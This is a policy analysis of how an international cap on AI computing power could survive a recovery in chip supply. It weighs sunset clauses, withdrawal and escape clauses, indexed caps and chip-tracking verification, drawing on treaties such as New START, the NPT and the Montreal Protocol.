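Plan A's main protection is to put each side's hardware within the other's reach. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from China. China would build in Canada, and its chips would depend on messages from the United States. If one side caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

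Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Suppose China caught the United States cheating in 2040, when the plan would give the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. If each destroyed the other's data centres, they would be left with the chips in protected storage, of which the United States would hold 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. China's compute would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth, so China might prefer to race.

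A government would also have to destroy the cheater's fabs, or the cheater could soon replace the lost chips. Plan A puts fabs and AI-run factories in special zones that the other side could easily attack. But by then these zones would contain most of the physical economy, and Forethought thinks neither government would be likely to destroy them. It points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, a trivial matter by comparison.

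### Whether to let the fabs open

Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first, of banning compute growth and fab construction while software improves slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, but would find it very hard to demolish valuable fabs. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that larger models can reason in ways that are easier for people to read. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply might gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

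Forethought's argument is strongest during a disruption, when the fabs don't yet exist and nobody has to tear anything down. It is weaker in the 2026 memory shortage because manufacturers have already begun building and customers have paid in advance.

Under a ban on new fabs, supply could not begin to recover unless the ban was broken or relaxed. Other countries could see a large construction site and would have years to object. Under Plan A, the recovery would break no rule, and members could keep the extra chips. They would be tempted by having chips they could not use for the most valuable research, while their rivals also had more chips every year.

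The MIRI draft is closer to Plan A on this point than its much stricter training limit suggests. Unless the United States and China agreed to cap production, monitored fabs could keep making chips, which the chips' owners could use to run old models but not to train large new ones. As the stock of chips grew, the response window would shrink even if nobody cheated, as in Gan's model.

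## Clauses and physical arrangements that could keep a limit in force

Governments that sign a compute agreement during a shortage can specify when the limit ends, who has to act to change it, and when a party may exceed it. They can also count the world's AI chips and put inspectors in chip factories before supply recovers.

### Why governments choose agreements that end

The political scientist Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date often makes a promise easier to believe, even though a promise without one sounds more serious. Her evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dated 1925 to 2004. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that the typical agreement in this sample has a fixed term, as do over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental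 ones.

She attributes this to uncertainty. Governments know when they sign an agreement that price shocks, new technology or political change can alter what each side gains from it. By her count, 60 per cent of the agreements faced high uncertainty of this kind, and these were more likely to have a fixed term. A short term lets a government make a promise it can keep for a few years and then renegotiate.

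The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is her best example for a compute cap, because it set export quotas while some members' production was growing quickly. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow more coffee and wanted shares that could change. A fixed term satisfied both groups, and members divided the quotas again in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the last. A compute agreement might need similar adjustments if one country's fabs opened before another's.

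Koremenos counts the end of the coffee quotas as a success, because prices had stabilised and the United States no longer needed the scheme to keep Latin America on its side in the Cold War. In a less flattering account, the members suspended the quotas in July 1989 because they could not agree on how to divide them, and coffee prices roughly halved within months. Repeated bargaining had kept the system going, with interruptions, for about a quarter of a century before those negotiations failed.

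Her data show which agreements governments give an end date, but not whether those agreements hold up better when compliance becomes more burdensome. Governments in a chip shortage also face a slightly different uncertainty from coffee exporters, who did not know who would gain from the next few years. These governments know that a fixed cap will become more burdensome, but not when, or for whom most. A short agreement would help them more with dividing compute than with the overall rise in that burden.

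### An expiry date close to the recovery

Parties that don't know when new fabs will open have a reason to keep complying, since the agreement might last another year. A sunset clause can remove that reason by setting a final year.

The payoffs from the repeated game show how much depends on the timing. Take a government that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. After the recovery, breaking out gains it 6 at once, while each further year of the agreement is worth 2 more than a race. If renewal would make the agreement permanent, it is worth

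0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

After the recovery, breaking out gains the government 6 and renewal is worth 18, so in the last year of the term it will comply only if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 33 per cent. During the shortage, breaking out gains only 1, so a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. If the renewal would last only five years, it is worth about 7.4, and the chance needed after the recovery rises to 81 per cent.

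An expiry date during the shortage is therefore much safer than one after it, but nobody can be sure of choosing one. If new fabs are equally likely to open at any time between two and five years after signing, a four-year term has a one-in-three chance of ending within six months of the opening. A term that ends just before the opening is also awkward. In the example of the 120-unit cap, a party that renewed at the end of year 2 would have given up nothing so far but would give up 45 per cent of its potential compute in the next year.

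Governments could avoid this by renewing early, before the cap starts to constrain them, but they may prefer to wait. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) shows that negotiators who are optimistic about their future bargaining power tend to delay a deal until just before the deadline. Two governments with fabs under construction could easily both be optimistic.

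New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, came close to this in 2021. It had entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments used that extension two days before the treaty would have ended, so a further one would have required a new agreement. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, and neither government had to withdraw or break a rule for its limits to end.

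The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also began with a fixed term. *The Continent of International Law* notes that its members were still negotiating its duration six years into the talks. They settled on 25 years from 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

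In May 1995 the conference chose an indefinite extension. Supporters clearly had a majority, so the members adopted it without a vote, along with promises of stricter reviews and progress on disarmament. Governments that preferred a shorter extension could not block it.

The wording of the two clauses explains part of the difference, but the treaties also imposed different restrictions. Most NPT members in 1995 had no plans for a bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which would have given up more, had never joined. New START restricted the two largest nuclear arsenals when relations between their owners were terrible and the United States was worried about China's growing arsenal, which the treaty did not cover. A compute agreement between the United States and China would resemble New START in this respect. Majority voting would not help either, because with only two parties a majority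 requires both to agree.

An agreement could instead expire a set time, say four years, after fab output passes an agreed level. Nobody would have to forecast when supply would recover. But a government with influence over large chipmakers could delay or hasten the expiry by changing how much those companies produce.

### Limits that stay unless someone acts

New START's limits ended because the parties did nothing. Finke's five-year cap would also lapse if the parties did nothing, while the MIRI draft's limits and the whaling moratorium stay in place when members disagree.

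This default can greatly affect whether a limit survives. Suppose two governments each have an 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep a limit, independently of each other. If the limit lapses unless both renew it, it has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, chance of surviving. If it instead stays in force until one of them withdraws, and only three in ten dissatisfied governments would withdraw, each has a 6 per cent chance of leaving. The limit then has a 0.94 × 0.94, or 88 per cent, chance of surviving.

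Some evidence suggests that withdrawing from a treaty harms a state more than it appears to. Schmidt studied the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state leaves one, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. A government that lets an agreement expire probably suffers less, because it has broken no commitment and shares the blame.

The invented percentages leave out what a dissatisfied government does if it stays. It might cheat, or threaten to withdraw to get a higher cap. A stronger default also gives each party a veto over loosening the limit, and a party that can't get a sensible change may see no alternative to leaving.

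A ratchet makes a limit easier to tighten than to loosen. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best-known procedure for tightening one. Its members can use an "adjustment" to change the schedule for any chemical the protocol already covers. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every member about six months after official notice, without ratification by national parliaments. To cover a new chemical, members have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

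Members used the procedure quickly. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996.

In a compute agreement, an adjustment could lower a FLOP threshold as algorithms improved, and an amendment could extend the agreement to a new kind of chip. But the two-thirds voting rule would help little if there were only two parties, because either could block a change. They would have to agree at signing on a schedule that tightened automatically, or let a technical body make small changes within a fixed range.

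The Montreal Protocol also became cheaper to tighten over time because industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals. After a chip recovery, each tightening of a compute agreement would cost more than the one before. The Protocol's procedure let governments act quickly on something they already wanted to do, but it has never had to hold them to a limit that was becoming much more expensive for all of them.

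### Slow exits

In a sample of 234 international agreements, 70 per cent have clauses that let members withdraw, according to Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. Only 13, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date.

Drafters can still make leaving slow by requiring a long notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why a right to leave after long notice might attract members. The right to leave insures a government against a change in circumstances, and the notice period protects it from another member's sudden exit.

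Huikuri (2023) compares how much withdrawal terms vary. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Under the Paris climate agreement, a member had to wait three years before giving a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election that he lost. His successor rejoined within months. A similar waiting period in a compute agreement could delay an exit until a new government chose to stay. The American government could easily wait, though, because the Paris agreement did not oblige it to meet its emissions target.

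The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, is stricter still. Investments made before a country leaves stay protected for 20 years, during which investors can still take its government to arbitration (IISD, 2024). More than ten members have left or announced that they will, and they still face the risk of arbitration.

A compute agreement could copy the idea by keeping the limit in force on all chips that a party acquired as a member for several years after that party withdraws. This would be harder to enforce than the energy clause. An energy investor who wins an arbitration against a government can ask courts in other countries to seize that government's assets, but no court could switch off a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Compliance would therefore depend on the goodwill of a government that had just chosen to leave.

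### Paying to exceed the limit

An escape clause gives a party under pressure an alternative to withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why almost all trade agreements have one. Governments sign such agreements without knowing how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. If the pressure becomes intense and the rules allow no exception, a government may abandon the agreement. With an escape clause, it can protect an industry for a while, accept a penalty and then return to the agreed terms. The other members tolerate this because they may want to do the same one day.

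In one model of an escape clause, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using it, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which domestic pressure changes at random each period. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they ignore the clause and leave the agreement when domestic pressure becomes severe.

Suppose future cooperation is worth 8 to a government, and exceeding the limit gains it 1 in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, it would keep to the limit in ordinary years and break the agreement in a crisis. If an escape clause let it exceed the limit in return for a penalty of 5, it would still keep to the limit in ordinary years. In a crisis it would exceed the limit and accept the penalty, because if it refused it would lose future cooperation worth 8. Any penalty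 between 1 and 8 gives the same result.

A supply recovery lasts, unlike the shocks in this model. If exceeding the limit gains the government 10 every year, it will pay any penalty below 8 every year and leave the agreement if the penalty is above 8, so no penalty makes it keep the limit. The clause would turn the cap into something like a tax on extra chips, which might slow their growth but would not stop it.

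Trade protection is also easier to reverse. A government can remove a tariff when the crisis is over, but chips bought during an exception remain in use for years, and a model trained during one can't be untrained. A compute agreement could require a party to store or destroy the extra chips afterwards, although that party would have little incentive to comply. The agreement could instead let the other side add chips in proportion, as the naval treaty of 1930 did with warships. That removes the advantage of using the clause, but each use leaves both sides with more computing power.

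Escape clauses are therefore better suited to narrow emergencies, such as a pandemic in which a government needs a large training run for medical research. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT arms control agreements had no escape clause, so there is little precedent for one between nuclear rivals.

Rosendorff and Milner also thought that sunset clauses had greater drawbacks than escape clauses and were less common. In the wider sample, however, only 19 per cent of agreements have escape clauses, while the typical agreement has an end date. Rosendorff and Milner were writing mainly about trade, and governments facing a slow, lasting change may have good reason to prefer a fixed term.

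### A cap that rises with supply

Governments could also plan for the recovery by letting the cap rise with supply. In the 120-unit example, the party would have 220 units in year 3 and 420 in year 4 without a cap. An indexed cap might rise by half of any growth beyond 120 units, which would set it at 170 units in year 3 (120 + 50) and 270 in year 4 (120 + 150).

| | Fixed cap | Indexed cap | No cap |
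|---|---|---|---|
| Units held in year 3 | 120 | 170 | 220 |
| Units forgone in year 3 | 100 (45%) | 50 (23%) | 0 |
| Units held in year 4 | 120 | 270 | 420 |
| Units forgone in year 4 | 300 (71%) | 150 (36%) | 0 |
| Response window at the year 4 stock, in months | 15.8 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

Indexing weakens the limit. By year 4 the party has more than twice the compute it would have under the fixed cap. The last row applies the formula for equal rivals from Gan's model and assumes that both countries have also paused research, have grown at the same rate and add no more chips after year 4. Indexing gives them about five months less warning than the fixed cap, but two months more than no cap.

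Whether an indexed cap is easier to keep depends on how much the remaining restraint is worth. In the repeated game after recovery, a party gains 6 by breaking out and loses 2 a year in a race, so the minimum weight it must place on the future to keep the agreement is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. If indexing halves the gain from breakout to 3 and the agreement is still worth 2 a year, the minimum falls to 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. But if half the restraint brings only half the benefit, the minimum is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and the parties have weakened the limit without making it more stable. Indexing works best if most of the danger comes from the fastest growth, but experts disagree about whether it does.

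The index must also be tied to something inspectors can measure. Once a cap is in force, nobody can observe how many chips a party would have bought without it. Inspectors could measure world fab output instead, but a cap tied to that would reward governments for building fabs. Tying it to each country's own output would be worse, since a government could raise its own limit by subsidising a factory. Setting the yearly increases at signing avoids this problem, but they could be far too generous if supply recovered late.

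### What inspectors can set up during a shortage

All these clauses depend on being able to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that owners have not declared, and making sure monitored chips follow the rules. They find that locating undeclared chips is the hardest part, particularly if a small number is enough to break the agreement.

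New chips are easier to track because so few plants can make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the plant through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If tracking works, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement begins, since no new ones could be diverted afterwards. Chips hidden before then will also wear out.

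A supply recovery therefore need not make the limit harder to verify, even though it puts so much pressure on it. A disruption is an especially good time to start tracking chips, because the installed base is hardly growing, so a census will not be out of date before it is finished, and inspectors can be inside the fabs before they reopen. In a demand-driven shortage, the fabs are already running at full speed. If tracking started a year late and the world's stock of AI chips tripled in that year, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of all AI chips would have left the factory untracked during the delay.

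The census would start from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole, and the remainder to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had matched only 15 per cent of all chips to particular buildings, although it had looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Investigators need sales records, informants and inspections to find smaller ones.

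Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to keep track of them, which for now means keeping them in declared buildings. According to the notes to the MIRI draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, this is the only feasible option short of destroying the existing chips, because current chips are not secure enough to monitor from a distance. Large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

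*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how future chips could prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, because someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Tracking where chips are would be enough to enforce a cap on chip stocks but not one on training runs, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections particularly promising for restricting training. Inspectors might allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but they could not efficiently exchange with other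 groups the updates needed to train a large model.

| Arrangement | Readiness | Coverage of chips made after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres with inspectors and cameras | possible now | yes, if all new chips go there |
| Tracking from fab to data centre | possible now, with access to the plants | yes |
| Limits on data connections | small changes to existing technology, plus physical access | yes, if inspectors check each site |
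| Chips that report their location securely | two to five years of development | yes, if ready in time |
| Secure add-on processors that control what a chip may do | under two years to design and test one version, then fitting | yes, at the factory or later |

The times in the table are developers' and advocates' estimates from 2024 and 2025. According to the notes to the MIRI draft, there was no significant progress on secure chips in the year after one of the main estimates. Companies have begun with simpler measures, such as the optional software Nvidia announced in December 2025, which lets data centre operators check where their chips are. This helps honest owners, but a government that wanted to hide chips could leave the software switched off.

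Replacing fabs lost in a disruption is also estimated to take two to five years, so a delay in developing secure chips could matter a lot. In the earlier example, the party without a cap grows from 120 to 420 units in years 3 and 4. If secure chips are ready when the recovery begins, 300 of its 420 units (71 per cent) will have the new features by the end of year 4. If they are a year late, 200 units (48 per cent) will have them, and if they are two years late, none will. In that case, engineers could fit devices to existing chips. The MIRI notes express optimism that this would take one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

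The agreement would have to cover hardware that does not exist when governments sign. A list of named fabs would miss new ones, and a list of chip models would soon be obsolete. A rule based on a performance measure, such as the MIRI draft's H100-equivalents, would last longer, but a developer might still try to use chips that the rule did not cover, such as those made for video games.

Scher and Thiergart warn that most verification methods need years of research, though inspectors with good access can often work without these methods. Access is mainly a political problem. Most of the key chip plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States and China could not set up the system by themselves. Both would also have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

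Accurate counting could shorten an agreement. Bowen models two parties that each join hoping the agreement will favour them over the other, and quit once convinced that it doesn't. Vague terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. A chip registry would speed it up by showing a government every month how far its rival was pulling ahead under the rules. Doing without a registry would still be hard, because a government that can't count its rival's chips may assume the rival has exceeded the limit.

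### Governments that refuse or leave

A government that foresees the recovery of supply may refuse terms that would keep a limit in force afterward. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, accepts that states may not commit themselves if they expect circumstances to change what they gain. Strict terms also take time to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that talks on agreements without a fixed term or other short horizon lasted twice as long as talks on the rest. This fits Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over a deal they expect to last. The agreements may also have covered different subjects, so the lack of an end date may not explain all of the delay. But if a temporary deal took one year to negotiate and a permanent one took two, a two-year shortage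 would be over by the time the permanent deal was ready.

Flexible terms should make an agreement easier to sign. Rosendorff and Milner argue that some trade agreements would have been politically impossible without escape clauses, because the initial division of gains matters less if governments can depart from it later. But a flexible agreement also restrains its members less. In year 4 of the example, the indexed cap prevents 150 units of growth and the fixed cap prevents 300. The indexed cap therefore prevents more growth on average only if governments are more than twice as likely to sign it and keep it until then. That is plausible if the realistic alternative is no agreement, but much less so if a strict deal is achievable.

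Trying to remove every reason to leave would also be a mistake. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents a model in which the possibility of a later exit makes a less demanding initial agreement best, but the agreement should still be demanding enough that someone might leave. A limit that the United States and China were certain to keep after the recovery would probably be too loose to be useful.

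Governments might find it easier to agree on the registry and fab inspections first, because counting chips requires them to give up secrecy but no computing power. The same agreement could include a cap that takes effect automatically once supply recovers, so that governments wouldn't have to vote for it when they were least willing to. A government that disliked the cap could still refuse to sign, or leave before it took effect.

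No clause can stop a powerful state from leaving, and inspectors can stay only while their hosts allow it, but both can give other governments warning. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had nearly four years to respond. By contrast, a government that expelled inspectors from a large data centre would already have the chips and could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within days.
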